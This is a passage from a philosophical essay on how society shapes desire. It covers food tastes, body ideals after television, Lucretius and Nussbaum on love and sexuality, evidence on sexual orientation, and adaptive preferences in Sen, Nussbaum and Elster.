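Society can also change when people stop eating without teaching them an opinion. In an experiment that Stevenson and Boutelle review, researchers randomly assigned 100 lean students with fairly healthy diets to eat either a breakfast high in sugar and saturated fat or a healthier one with about the same number of calories for five days. Over that time, the effect of a test breakfast on hunger and fullness shrank in the first group relative to the second. If that result holds up over longer periods, a town's cafés could make its people harder to fill simply through the food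 they serve. Their overeating would then have a social cause, but there would be no false belief for an argument like Epicurus's to remove.

Hristakeva, Liaukonyte and Feler (2025), in *The No-Hunger Games*, linked American households' receipts to survey answers about GLP-1 drugs. A household's grocery spending fell by 5 to 6 per cent within six months of a member starting one of these drugs. An observer without the survey would see a family buying less food, and could just as easily attribute the change to a diet, a lost job or a teenager leaving home.

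### The preferred food

Even the newborns to whom the Epicureans appealed had already tasted some of the flavours in their mothers' food. Flavours from a mother's food pass into the amniotic fluid, which the fetus swallows, and later into her milk.

Mennella and colleagues, in *Prenatal and postnatal flavor learning by human infants* (2001), tested whether what a mother drinks during pregnancy and breastfeeding changes what her baby likes. They randomly assigned 46 pregnant women to three groups. The first group drank carrot juice four days a week for three weeks late in pregnancy, then water while breastfeeding. The second drank water late in pregnancy, then carrot juice during the first two months of breastfeeding. The third drank water in both periods. When the babies were nearly six months old and had never eaten carrots, their mothers fed them plain cereal one day and cereal made with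 carrot juice another day.

Babies who had been exposed to the flavour in the womb or through breast milk made fewer negative faces at the carrot cereal than at the plain one. Babies whose mothers drank water showed no such difference. Mothers, who did not know what the study was testing, also thought that the babies exposed before birth enjoyed the carrot cereal more. But the differences in how much the babies ate and how long they fed were not statistically significant, so the amount eaten would not, on its own, have been reliable evidence of a preference.

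A newer study tested babies before most of them could have learned much about flavors from milk. In *Flavor learning and memory in utero* (2025), Ustun-Elayan, Blissett and colleagues gave pregnant women capsules of powdered carrot or kale for three weeks, then tested the babies' reactions to both smells about three weeks after birth. Babies made fewer crying faces and more laughing faces at the smell they had been exposed to in the womb, even if it was kale, which is bitter. Only 32 babies remained from a group of 99, mostly because of the pandemic, and a newborn's facial expressions don't show whether it will like kale as an adult. Still, both studies found that a liking can come from other people's habits without coming from their opinions, since a fetus can't hold groundless beliefs about food.

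Chili pepper is harder to like because it hurts. Rozin spent a month in a village near Oaxaca in southern Mexico. He says in WGBH's *How do we grow to like the foods we once hated* (2015) that people there put chili on virtually every savoury food. Improbable Research's *Some chimps like it [spiced crackers] hot* (2010) quotes his observation that almost everyone over five or six liked the burn. None of the village's animals preferred chili, though they ate it every day in the garbage.

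Rozin and Deborah Schiller set out possible explanations for the liking of chili in *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans* (1980), which draws on interviews and measurements in Mexico and the United States. Eating food with slowly increasing amounts of chili seemed to be enough to produce the liking. Rozin and Schiller found that chili lovers still feel the burn but have come to enjoy the sensation that puts other people off.

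Rozin and Schiller don't claim to know why people come to enjoy the burn of chili pepper. The burn may become pleasant because it comes with good things, such as tastier beans or the family's approval. Or people may enjoy it as they enjoy a roller coaster, because their body reacts as if in danger while they know they are safe. The second explanation includes a belief, and we could test its role. If a diner suddenly thought the pepper was injuring his mouth, he should stop enjoying it. On the first explanation, he might still like the taste even if he stopped eating.

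Neither explanation makes liking chili a mistake. In Epicurus's terms, the taste looks natural but unnecessary. It could become more demanding if people came to think that a meal without chili was not a meal. Rozin's lecture slides, *Chili pepper and reversal of innate aversions*, include an early Spanish report that Mexicans without chili "do not think they are eating". A hungry person who believes that may refuse good beans, and Epicurus could argue against that belief.

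Receipts are better evidence of tastes than of hunger. If a household keeps buying chilies after the price doubles and ignores cheap mustard, somebody there probably wants chilies, but an observer can't tell who from the receipts. In Rozin's village the youngest children disliked chili, and an economist who treated the family as a single shopper would have assumed they shared their parents' taste.

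### The body people want

Before television came to the Fijian province of Nadroga in 1995, people there admired large bodies and hearty appetites, and relatives worried when someone lost weight. Anne Becker, an anthropologist and psychiatrist, and her colleagues surveyed 63 girls at two secondary schools within a month of television's arrival, and 65 girls at the same schools three years later. The girls answered a questionnaire about attitudes to eating, on which a score above 20 suggests a problem. Eight girls (13 per cent) scored above 20 in 1995, and 19 (29 per cent) did in 1998. No girls in the 1995 survey reported making themselves vomit to control their weight, but seven in the 1998 survey did.

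In 1998, 69 per cent of the girls said they had dieted, and 74 per cent felt too big or fat at least sometimes. The researchers hadn't asked about dieting in 1995, because earlier fieldwork had found it rare, so there is no matching figure for the first group. Most of the 30 girls they interviewed in 1998 said that television had changed how they or their friends felt about their bodies, and many wanted to look more like the characters they watched.

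This is suggestive, but a before-and-after comparison this small is weak evidence by itself. The two surveys covered different girls, and if two fewer had scored high in 1998, the difference would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. More seriously, the study had no comparison group without television. Fiji was moving from subsistence farming to a cash economy in the same years, and Becker herself describes rapid social and economic change. A girl who had begun to compete for paid work might have worried about her weight even without television. The questionnaire also doesn't diagnose an eating disorder, and binge eating did not increase.

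A later Fijian study compared girls in places with different access to television. In a news report on the study, Annie Koval says that a girl's symptoms depended more on whether her friends had access to television than on how much she watched herself. This suggests that the girls were teaching one another. However, television owners were concentrated in town, so it is also hard here to separate the effect of television from that of the rest of urban life.

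Villages on the Caribbean coast of Nicaragua offer a better test. The government was extending the electricity grid there, so neighbouring villages with similar ways of life had very different access to television. People saw almost no magazines or internet content. For *Television Consumption Drives Perceptions of Female Body Attractiveness* (2020), Boothroyd, Jucker and colleagues asked 299 people in seven villages to rate photographs of women. Those who watched more television preferred slimmer figures, even after allowing for a range of other differences. The team also followed individuals in one village for three years, and some of those who began watching more television came to prefer slimmer women.

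The researchers then ran an experiment in two places with little access to media, where looking at pictures of fashion models shifted people's idea of the best body size. Wages and schooling are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The experiment doesn't show how long the shift lasts, or whether anyone ate less because of it. The researchers had also tested a rival explanation, that people prefer heavier women where food is short, and found that villagers' nutrition did not predict their preferences once they accounted for other factors.

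Boothroyd and colleagues suggest two ways in which pictures could do this. People who see many thin bodies may come to find them normal, and so more attractive, which need not involve any opinion. Or viewers may notice that the thin people on screen are rich and admired, and conclude that thinness is worth having. Only the second fits Epicurus's account. In Fiji, 40 per cent of the girls interviewed gave reasons of this second kind, saying that losing weight would help them get a job or be more useful at home.

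Epicurus would have asked those girls whether being thin gets anyone a job. It might, if employers had been watching the same programmes, and the girls' belief would then have some basis. Their desire could still do more harm than good, because the older ideal of a larger body had a practical use where food sometimes runs out. Young (2020) notes that in one of the Nicaraguan villages with television, people most favoured a body mass index of 22.5. A woman of that build who lost a stone in a bad fishing season would fall to 19.3, close to the bottom of the healthy range.

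An observer with Nadroga's shopping records would probably not have noticed the change in what the girls wanted. Parents did much of the feeding, and nearly a third of the girls said their parents wanted them to eat more than the girls thought was enough. Average body mass index was about the same in both surveys. The researchers found no confirmed use of laxatives or diuretics for weight loss, and suspected that the girls had no money to buy them. Televisions would probably have stood out most among the purchases, since 41 per cent of the girls' households owned one in 1995 and 71 per cent did in 1998.

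## Sexual desire and romantic love

Lucretius, in *De Rerum Natura* (trans. William Ellery Leonard, 1916), bases his account of romantic love on how it differs from hunger. Food enters the body and ends hunger, but a lover can't take in the person he loves. Like other Epicureans, Lucretius thought people see because thin films of atoms peel off every surface and strike their eyes. A man gazing at a beautiful face takes in only these films, which can't fill him as food does. Lucretius compares him to a thirsty man who dreams of drinking from a river and stays thirsty however much he drinks.

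Touching the other person doesn't help. Lovers press together as if each were trying to pass into the other's body, but they can't do that or rub anything off to keep. They rest briefly after sex, and then the craving returns. According to *Trying To Drink From a Raging River*, a plainer modern translation of the passage, the more we have of this one thing, the more "our heart burns for it".

Lucretius regards the sexual urge itself as bodily. In his account, seed collects in a mature body, the sight of someone attractive stirs it, and discharging it brings relief. He argues that women feel the urge too, since female animals would not otherwise accept males. Epicureans classed this desire as natural but unnecessary, and Lucretius sees nothing wrong with satisfying it.

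According to Lucretius, a man in love adds two false beliefs to sexual desire. He believes that the body that aroused his desire can end it, and that the woman he loves is better than she is. Lucretius illustrates the second belief with a list of flattering names. The lover says that a woman who stammers "sweetly lisps", that one who never speaks is modest, and that one who is nearly dead of coughing is delicate. In the Latin, most of these names are Greek, the language of much of the love poetry that educated Romans read, and Plato had made a similar list about three centuries earlier. A Roman lover could therefore borrow his compliments instead of inventing them. He didn't need anyone to teach him the belief about bodies, which Lucretius traces to the images themselves.

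Lucretius thinks the safest cure for love is to act early. A man should avoid whatever reminds him of the woman, turn his mind to other things, and have sex with other people before he becomes attached to one. If it's too late for that, he should stop ignoring that there are other women, that he lived without this one before, and that she has bodily smells like anyone else. Her maids laugh about the smells behind her back, and a lover who weeps and hangs garlands on her doorstep would look for an excuse to leave if she let him in and he noticed them.

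Lucretius's comparison with food doesn't show that love in general is insatiable. Rest ends a man's tiredness even though he takes nothing into his body, and by Lucretius's own account, the sexual urge ends when the body loses something. So love can't be insatiable just because the lover takes nothing in. His argument does work against a lover who wants to possess another person completely, since nobody can do that. But many lovers want company and affection in return, and they often get them.

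Lucretius seems to allow for this. He says that if a woman is kind and has a good mind, her lover should overlook her faults and make allowances for human weakness. He also says a plain woman can win a man's love by her conduct and tidy habits, because living with someone wears down resistance as dripping water wears through stone. In *The Therapy of Desire*, Nussbaum reads these lines as describing the aim of the treatment, which is to lead the lover past obsession and disgust so that he can care for an actual person. This kind of love also has a history, since it develops over years of living together, but Lucretius doesn't call it an illusion.

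An observer with the lover's financial records would see him spend his inheritance on emeralds, purple cloth and fine shoes from Sicyon, month after month. The observer couldn't tell from these purchases whether he enjoys giving presents, fears a rival, or expects the next gift to end a craving that persisted after the last ten.

### Nussbaum on what society shapes

Nussbaum returned to the subject in "Constructing Love, Desire, and Care", which appeared in the collection *Sex, preference, and family* and later in her own *Sex and Social Justice* (1999). She argues that societies shape people's emotions, their sexual desires and what they find erotic in a body. She also argues that biology limits this shaping, and that people can still criticise what they have learned and choose differently.

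Nussbaum's case about emotions starts from the ancient idea that emotions depend on beliefs. Lucretius's lover is jealous when he sees the trace of a smile on the woman's face because he believes that the smile is for someone else and that he is losing something he had a claim to. People learn from others what a partner may claim, so a society that taught different claims would produce jealousy on different occasions. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), she discusses the anthropologist Jean Briggs's account of the Utku, an Inuit people who thought anger fit only for small children. Utku adults tried to avoid it, and Briggs offended them by losing her temper. Their teaching changed when adults got angry and how they judged themselves for it, but it did not remove the capacity for anger, which they expected to see in every child.

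In *Martha Nussbaum, Essentialism, and Human Sexuality*, Ball (2010) uses Nussbaum's writings to identify which parts of sexuality she considers universal and which she considers local. Nussbaum says that sexual need and desire belong to nearly every human life, and that pleasure and sexual contact occur everywhere. But each society marks certain practices as important, and she thinks it also creates desires for them. For example, a person might strongly want a white wedding, which nobody could have wanted before white weddings existed.

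The bodies people find erotic also change over time. Greek painters of the sixth century BC gave the god Dionysus a full beard, but in the later fifth century artists made him look soft and girlish. The classicist Konstan, drawing on Kenneth Dover's study of Greek homosexuality, reports that a taste for softer physiques in young men seems to have emerged in the fourth century. Vases and statues are indirect evidence, because artistic fashions may not match people's sexual preferences. Still, the change resembles the one in Nicaragua, where people who watched more television preferred slimmer women.

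Nussbaum drew on Greek texts in 1993 when she testified in a case about Amendment 2, a change to Colorado's constitution that would have stopped lesbians, gay men and bisexuals from seeking legal protection against discrimination. Three conservative philosophers, John Finnis, Robert George and Harvey Mansfield, had given statements for the state saying that the Greek tradition condemned homosexuality. Nussbaum disputed this. She later wrote that the major Greek philosophers saw sexual desire between men as a possible source of love, friendship and intellectual ambition, and that Greek texts "force us to confront the fact" that much of what modern people consider natural is particular to their own culture.

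Nussbaum's argument leaves room to criticize what a society teaches about sex, because those lessons include beliefs, and beliefs can be false. Robeyns (1999), in *Boekbespreking van*, a review of *Sex and Social Justice*, gives the example of prostitution, which Nussbaum compares with other jobs in which people take money for the use of their bodies. Nussbaum concludes that the stigma rests mostly on beliefs nobody can defend. Robeyns also notes that Nussbaum puts a lot of weight on disagreement within each culture. A woman who grows up hearing that wives shouldn't enjoy sex may also have an aunt who disagrees, and can compare how the two views affect the people who hold them.

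According to Ball, Nussbaum reaches her list of central human needs by evaluating people's experience, and rejects the idea that facts about human nature alone could determine what belongs on it. Her case for including sexual satisfaction therefore doesn't depend on its being natural, which avoids the difficulty Epicurus had with newborn babies. But she must argue for each item on the list, and someone who values celibacy may dispute the inclusion of sex. She answers that people should have the opportunity for sexual satisfaction, which a monk can decline.

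### Categories of people and the attractions people have

The claim that society constructed the category "homosexual" is easily confused with the claim that society caused some men to be attracted to men. Handedness shows the difference. A school that lists its left-handed pupils, gives them a name and treats them as a problem has created a category. Being on the list is a social fact about a child, but the school didn't make those children left-handed.

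The French historian and philosopher Michel Foucault is the main source of the claim about categories. In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), he wrote that older civil and church law treated sodomy as a type of forbidden act that anyone might commit. Nineteenth-century doctors and psychiatrists began to treat the person who committed it as a type of human being, with a characteristic childhood and a case history. They believed his sexuality affected everything about him. Ball reports that the word "homosexual" didn't exist until the second half of that century. The historian Robert Padgug concluded that homosexual behaviour may be universal, but that homosexual identity is modern.

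The classicist David Halperin found that sexual roles in classical Athens depended more on social status than on whether a partner was male or female. Adult male citizens held nearly all the power, and women, boys, foreigners and slaves ranked below them. Konstan quotes Halperin as saying that Athenians understood sexual penetration as a form of domination, so a citizen was supposed to take the active part with someone of lower standing. A citizen who pursued both boys and women was unremarkable, but one who wanted to be penetrated risked disgrace.

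The American historian John Boswell disagreed. In 1980 he published a history of "gay people" in Europe from the start of the Christian era to the fourteenth century. He meant the phrase literally, because he believed that every Western society had included people who were set apart by their attraction to their own sex. He later added that many of them may not have thought of themselves in this way. He thought ancient and medieval writers knew the distinction but seldom mentioned it because it mattered little in their societies.

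With that addition, Boswell and Foucault disagree about less than their followers supposed. They could both be right, since there could always have been men who wanted only men even if doctors invented a new type of person to describe them. Halperin has argued that readers made too much of Foucault's contrast between what lawyers wrote about acts and what psychiatrists later wrote about people. Foucault wasn't making a claim about what kinds of people existed. Halperin also rejects the view that nobody connected sexual acts with kinds of people before the nineteenth century.

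A story in Plato's *Symposium* shows how one text can support both sides. The character Aristophanes says that human beings were once double creatures, some all male, some all female and some mixed. Zeus cut them in two, and each half now looks for the other. Boswell's supporters see three sexual orientations here. Halperin points out that males cut from an all-male creature want men while they are boys, and boys once they are men, so Aristophanes is still sorting by age. Nussbaum agrees with Halperin that the Greeks didn't divide people into homosexuals and heterosexuals, but she notes that Aristophanes casually refers to people with a lasting preference for their own sex, as if everyone knew some. Greeks could notice such a preference without basing a social category on it.

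Konstan gives reasons to doubt that people's desires followed the official Athenian pattern. In a comic dialogue by Lucian, a Greek writer of the second century AD, Zeus complains that women fall in love with the swan or bull he has turned into, but never with him. Eros tells him to put down the thunderbolt, curl his hair and wear purple, like Dionysus, whom women follow in crowds. Zeus wants to be loved but refuses to look soft, and settles for easier conquests. The joke works only if readers thought that real men sometimes wanted women to desire them.

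Part of Konstan's explanation is that Athenians considered self-control manly, so they expected women to have less self-control and stronger lusts. A man who looked like a woman might then seem both more desirable and more full of desire, as Dionysus and Homer's Paris did. This didn't fit the rule that one partner desires and the other is desired. Historians who infer Athenian desires from Athenian rules therefore have the same problem as an observer at the dinner table, because their evidence mostly shows which desires were considered polite.

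The American sociologists John Gagnon and William Simon went further than Foucault. In *Sexual Conduct* (1973), they argued that people learn sexual behaviour as actors learn a script, which tells them which situations are sexual, who may do what, and in what order. A doctor and a lover may touch the same part of someone's body, but the patient doesn't normally experience the examination as sex. In later work, Simon and Gagnon described scripts at three levels: the scenarios a culture supplies, the versions two people work out between them, and one person's fantasies. They doubted that people have a powerful underlying sexual drive that society releases or restrains.

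Scripts can explain much about the form desire takes, such as why someone finds a candlelit dinner exciting or expects the man to make the first move. They don't easily explain why a few boys are attracted to other boys in a town where every film, parent and priest supplies the same script about a boy and a girl, so something else must differ between those boys and their brothers.

### Evidence about attraction

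One way to look for genetic influence is to compare identical and fraternal twins. Identical twins share almost all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins are, and their upbringing wasn't also more alike, genes probably contribute to that trait.

Michael Bailey and Richard Pillard (1991) advertised in gay publications for gay and bisexual men who had a twin or an adoptive brother. They found that 52 per cent of the men's identical twins were also gay or bisexual, compared with 22 per cent of fraternal twins and 11 per cent of adoptive brothers. But a gay man with a gay twin may be more likely to answer an advertisement for a twin study. When Bailey, Dunne and Martin (2000) instead contacted people on an Australian twin register, the figure for identical twins was 20 per cent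 for men and 24 per cent for women.

Långström and colleagues (2010) used a survey of all adult twins in Sweden aged 20 to 47, with 3,826 complete pairs. They asked whether people had ever had a same-sex partner and, if so, how many. Genetic differences accounted for 34 to 39 per cent of the variation among men and 18 to 19 per cent among women. The family environment that twins share accounted for none of it among men and 16 to 17 per cent among women. The rest, more than 60 per cent in both sexes, came from whatever else makes twins in the same family differ.

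The result for men counts against the theory that parents make their sons gay by how they run the household, since that should make twin brothers alike. The remaining 60 per cent includes accidents before birth, illness, errors in people's answers and anything else that happened to only one twin, so it doesn't measure social influence alone. A twin study also couldn't detect an influence that reached every Swede equally. If Swedish culture made everybody's desires more romantic, it would affect identical and fraternal twins alike, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the effect.

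Ganna and colleagues (2019) looked for the genes directly, in data on 477,522 people in Britain and the United States. They found five places in the genome with a statistically reliable link to ever having had sex with someone of the same sex, each with a very small effect. Together, all the common genetic variants they tested accounted for between 8 and 25 per cent of the variation in this behaviour, and nobody could use them to predict what an individual would do.

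The study recorded a choice, which is an imperfect guide to attraction. It counted a man who had sex with another man once at school as a yes, and a man who had always wanted men but never had sex with one as a no. Many of the British participants were born in the 1940s, and some were adults before 1967, when England and Wales stopped treating all sex between men as a crime. Genes linked to risk-taking could therefore have affected the answers of that generation. Ganna and colleagues also found that the genetic influences on ever having a same-sex partner differed from those on the proportion of a person's partners who were of the same sex, which doesn't fit well with a single scale from straight to gay.

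A few medical disasters come closer to an experiment on upbringing. David Reimer, a Canadian born in 1965, lost his penis as a baby when a circumcision went wrong. His parents raised him as a girl on the advice of the psychologist John Money, who believed that upbringing determines whether a child grows up as a boy or a girl. Surgeons removed his testicles before he was two. He was unhappy as a girl, and at fourteen, when his father told him what had happened, he decided to live as a boy. Diamond and Sigmundson (1997) reported that he had always been attracted to women and had married one.

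Bailey, Vasey and colleagues (2016) found seven published cases of boys whom doctors had reassigned as girls in infancy, because of an accident or a birth defect, and whose later sexual attractions were recorded. All seven were mainly attracted to women. If parents and playmates taught children whom to want, most of the seven should have been attracted to men, as most girls are.

There were only seven cases, and the parents knew that their daughters had been born male, which may have affected how they treated them. The children had also been exposed to male hormones before birth, so we can't separate the effect of those hormones from the effect of genes. The cases are evidence that upbringing doesn't easily override whatever makes most males attracted to females, but they don't explain why a minority of males are attracted to males.

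The results of attempts to change sexual orientation support the same conclusion. Therapists have tried prayer, hypnosis, talk therapy and electric shocks. A task force of the American Psychological Association (2009) reviewed 83 studies published since 1960 and concluded that such efforts were unlikely to reduce same-sex attraction, and that some people had been harmed. The better-designed studies showed little change in what aroused people, although some people stopped acting on their attractions.

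The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer had seemed to find otherwise. In 2003 he published interviews with 200 people who said therapy had made them more heterosexual. He apologised in 2012 because he could not tell whether they were deceiving him or themselves. Dehlin and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,612 current and former Mormons with same-sex attractions, and at least 73 per cent of the men had tried to change, often for years. They had strong motives and a community urging them on, yet fewer than one in twenty of those who tried described any change in whom they were attracted to. The survey recruited volunteers online, so it may have missed people who were satisfied with the results and no longer considered themselves attracted to their own sex.

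Attraction can nevertheless change without anyone trying to change it. The psychologist Lisa Diamond followed 79 women who were lesbian, bisexual or unwilling to label themselves, and over ten years about two-thirds changed the label they used at least once. Their attractions changed less than their labels did. A woman who fell in love with a man might start calling herself bisexual although she was still mostly drawn to women. This is another reason not to infer people's attractions from the category they belong to.

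### Why a shaped desire can resist change

A man's attraction to men may owe little to teaching, but his wish to marry one depends on an institution of marriage, and probably on a childhood full of weddings. That wish is as much a social product as a wish to become a senator. Yet he may feel the attraction and the wish to marry as a single desire, and may be no more able to give up one than the other.

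A desire with a social form can be hard to change. A widow who learns that her idea of marriage came from Victorian novels, for example, still misses her husband. The desire may rest on an attraction that other people didn't create, so that new lessons change only how the person expresses it. It may have formed through thousands of small experiences, as Lucretius says love does when two people live together, and a single argument does little to counter them. Or many other things in the person's life may have come to depend on it.

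Whether people should try to change their desires is a separate question, which the philosopher Amia Srinivasan raised in "Does anyone have the right to sex?" (2018), later part of her book *The Right to Sex* (2021). She began with Elliot Rodger, who killed six people in California in 2014 and had written that women owed him sex. Srinivasan says that nobody owes anyone sex or desire, but she also thinks that racism, contempt for disabled people and similar patterns of exclusion affect which bodies many people find desirable. She argues that feminists who treat every sexual preference as beyond criticism, as long as everyone consents, leave those patterns unchallenged.

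The writer Andrea Long Chu had warned in "On Liking Women" (2018), an essay Srinivasan discusses, that trying to make desire conform to political principles does no good. She was thinking of 1970s feminists who urged women to become lesbians for political reasons, often without success. The evidence on changing sexual orientation supports her, at least about whether people desire men or women. Critics also worried that Srinivasan's argument would encourage men like Rodger, or suggest that a lesbian's lack of desire for men is a prejudice to overcome.

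In her book, Srinivasan replies that she never meant people to discipline their desires for the sake of justice. She hopes they might stop letting injustice discipline their desires. For example, someone may notice a slight attraction to a person his friends would laugh at, and can choose not to suppress it. This is less demanding than conversion therapy because the attraction already exists. But Chu's point still holds for anyone who examines himself honestly and finds no such attraction.

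The argument is stronger about some preferences than about others. A man who refuses to date anyone of a certain race may hold beliefs about those people that he could check, and his refusal may weaken if the beliefs turn out false. The philosopher Robin Zheng (2016) adds that a preference can burden people whatever caused it. When men pursue Asian American women because they are Asian, the women often wonder whether the men would have wanted any other Asian woman just as much. Attraction to one sex doesn't usually depend on a belief of this kind, since a gay man may think highly of women and still not be attracted to them.

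*Summary of Nussbaum & Its Tie To Sexual Ethics* (2019) describes a related example from Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development*, in which a woman in a bad marriage, in a community that forbids divorce, comes to believe that she prefers sex without pleasure because enjoying it would be a sin. Her belief is open to question, and she has had little chance to find out what she would want without it. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one that a person has fitted to limited options.

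Many campaigners for gay rights have argued that people are born gay and can't change, so it would be unfair to penalise them. The argument persuaded a lot of people, but it makes gay rights depend on the results of future twin studies. The philosopher and lawyer Edward Stein criticised it in *The mismeasure of desire* (1999). In his *Reply to Martha Nussbaum and Ian Hacking* (2002), he says that whether sexual orientations are natural kinds is irrelevant to the legal and ethical questions. He considers Nussbaum's more sophisticated version of the argument, but prefers to base gay rights on privacy and equality.

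Stein has the stronger argument. People can change their religion, and most learned it from their parents, but neither fact entitles a government to forbid it. Nor is a desire justified because it is hard to change, since a smoker's craving is hard to change too. The reasons in favour of a relationship between two men are that both want it, that it harms nobody, and that it may be among the best things in their lives. These reasons would still hold if a teacher had given them the idea.

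In his memoir *Christopher and His Kind* (1976), the novelist Christopher Isherwood describes asking himself in the 1920s whether he could learn to desire girls. He knew that his desire for boys had a private myth attached to it, and he wondered whether he could get excited about girls if he worked hard at it and invented another myth for them. He thought he might be able to, and that it would make his life easier because the state, the church, the press and his mother all wanted him to. Then he lost his temper because he couldn't see why he should. Swiderski, reviewing a book by the legal scholar David Richards, asks what we can learn from this anecdote about Isherwood's ethical predicament.

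## Preferences adapted to deprivation: Bengal widows and Indian women workers

In 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people near Calcutta about their health. Nussbaum reports in *Women and Human Development* that 45.6 per cent of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did. No widow chose "indifferent". Yet widows in India tended to be especially badly off in health and nutrition. Nussbaum takes the example from the economist Amartya Sen, who concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation show less dissatisfaction with it. A government that judged need by satisfaction would therefore overlook them.

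Epicurus worried about people who learn to want more than they need, while Sen worries that people can also learn to want less. The Bengal widows Sen described became a well-known example of adaptive preferences, which people fit to the few options they have.

### What the survey can show

The figures probably go back to Lal and Seal's *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949), which has the name of the All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health on its cover. The Singur clinic became part of the institute in 1944–45, according to the institute's *Rural Health Unit & Training Centre, Singur*, which is also consistent with the figures coming from this survey.

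Nussbaum gives no medical findings for the people who answered, so she is comparing what these widows said with how Indian widows fared in general. The Singur widows may in fact have been healthier than the widowers. Widowed men could remarry much more easily than widowed women, and the men who stayed single may have included many who were too old or ill to find a wife. Widows were also far more common than widowers. Jensen's *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India* reports that, in more recent decades, about 55 per cent of women aged sixty and above were widows, while about 15 per cent of men that age were widowers. Jensen attributes the difference partly to husbands being about six years older than their wives.

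Still, it's hard to believe that nearly all the widows were well a year after a famine. Some may have judged their health by that of other widows, who were no better off. Others may have known they were ill but kept quiet because their in-laws were listening, or because complaining had never brought a doctor. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) mentions a common observation that a rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, may find the question unintelligible or answer it for her whole family. The widowers' answers, on the other hand, could overstate their ill health. Nussbaum suggests that people used to being looked after may feel unusually discontented once the person who did so is gone.

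A widow who sincerely called her health good might still have taken medicine as soon as someone offered it, because describing her health didn't require her to rank one option above another. The survey is evidence about what people notice and say, and only indirectly about what they prefer.

By 2004 the difference had reversed, and older widows in India's National Sample Survey reported 13 per cent more illness than older widowers. They may have been sicker or more willing to say so, and the questions differed from those asked in 1944. But whatever kept the Singur widows from reporting illness evidently wasn't a permanent feature of widowhood. Researchers for another national survey interviewed people in 2004–05 and checked seven years later who had died. Widowhood was associated with a similar rise in the risk of death for women and men aged 25 to 59. If that was also true in 1944, the gap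 between the widows' answers and their actual condition may have been smaller than Sen supposed.

### Vasanti, Jayamma and a village without clean water

Nussbaum looks for adaptation in individual lives. Vasanti, a woman from Ahmedabad, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were painful and bad, but that women had to put up with them. She eventually left him and later helped other women report violent husbands to the police.

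Jayamma worked at a brick kiln in Kerala, where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children, and she also did all the housework. She would not have tolerated violence, but she did not see her low wages or the housework as wrong.

In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum also talked with severely malnourished women who had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached their village, they didn't consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered almost in chorus that they were cleaner now.

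According to Nussbaum, Vasanti had adapted least. She always knew that her situation was bad, but lacked only the idea that she had a right to a better one. Jayamma and the village women first had to recognize that something was wrong.

### How the fox changed his mind

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster described a mechanism for such changes in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a hungry fox who sees ripe grapes, can't reach them, and declares them too green. Elster asks why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if the available options have already shaped those wants. If satisfying wants is the standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm because he thinks they are sour, even though he thinks so only because he can't have them.

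Suppose some grapes from the same vine have fallen to the ground, where there are also beetles. The table shows how three foxes rank the food, best first, while the vine hangs low, after a farmer ties it up, and after it comes down again.

| | Vine low | Vine tied up | Vine low again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fox with sour grapes | Fresh grapes, fallen grapes, beetles | Beetles, fallen grapes, fresh grapes | Fresh grapes, fallen grapes, beetles |
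| A fox who learned something | Fresh grapes, fallen grapes, beetles | Beetles, fallen grapes, fresh grapes | Beetles, fallen grapes, fresh grapes |
| A fox with fewer options | Fresh grapes, fallen grapes, beetles | Fresh grapes, fallen grapes, beetles | Fresh grapes, fallen grapes, beetles |

While the vine is low, the sour-grapes fox eats the fresh grapes first, then the fallen ones, and leaves the beetles. After the farmer ties up the vine, the fox decides that its grapes are sour, so he eats the beetles and leaves the fallen grapes. The farmer put only the fresh grapes out of reach, but this reversed the fox's ranking of the other two foods. His choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, because he first chose fallen grapes over beetles and then beetles over fallen grapes, though both were available each time.

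The fox who learned something got a stomach ache from the grapes just before the farmer tied up the vine. An observer can't tell him from the fox with sour grapes until the vine comes down and only the sour-grapes fox goes back to eating grapes. Nussbaum explains that Elster relies on this difference. Elster thinks changes due to learning are likely to last, while adaptive preferences can easily reverse, like those of someone who prefers the city when in the city and the country when in the country. The fox with fewer options never changes his mind, and eats fallen grapes because they are the best he can get.

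In human cases, observers can rarely restore the missing option, and someone who has gone without it for forty years may need time to want it again.

Elster also distinguishes adaptation from character planning, in which people deliberately change what they want. A fox who knows he will never reach the grapes might try to acquire a taste for beetles, much as Epicurus's students trained themselves to get used to bread. Elster doesn't object to character planning, but he thinks adaptation undermines people's autonomy, their control over their own wants, because it happens without their noticing.

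Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with Elster's verdict but rejects his explanation, because most preferences form without our noticing. We don't choose to be hungry, for example, but eating when hungry isn't normally a failure of autonomy. Colburn proposes that adaptation depends on an explanation that has to stay hidden from the person. The fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he realises that he thinks so only because they are out of reach, but a poor man who has trained himself to like cheap food can know why he did it and still like it. Bovens, in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), looks instead at the result, and argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences while sour grapes doesn't.

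The fox is an imperfect model for Jayamma. He wanted the grapes before he gave them up, but Nussbaum doesn't suggest that Jayamma ever wanted equal pay. Nobody taught him to call the grapes sour, either. Sen's account is broader because it includes people who have always lived without something or have heard that it isn't for people like them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* similarly describes people who unconsciously adapt their preferences to oppressive social conditions. A lack of options and a value judgement she had been taught probably both shaped Jayamma's preferences. The kiln paid women less, and the people around her treated that as normal.

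### Whether its origin discredits a desire

John Stuart Mill thought men had taught women to accept their position because men benefited from it. In a passage of *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that Nussbaum quotes, he says that men wanted women's affection as well as their obedience, so they used education to convince girls that the ideal woman was submissive. If Mill is right, women have good reason to examine what they were taught.

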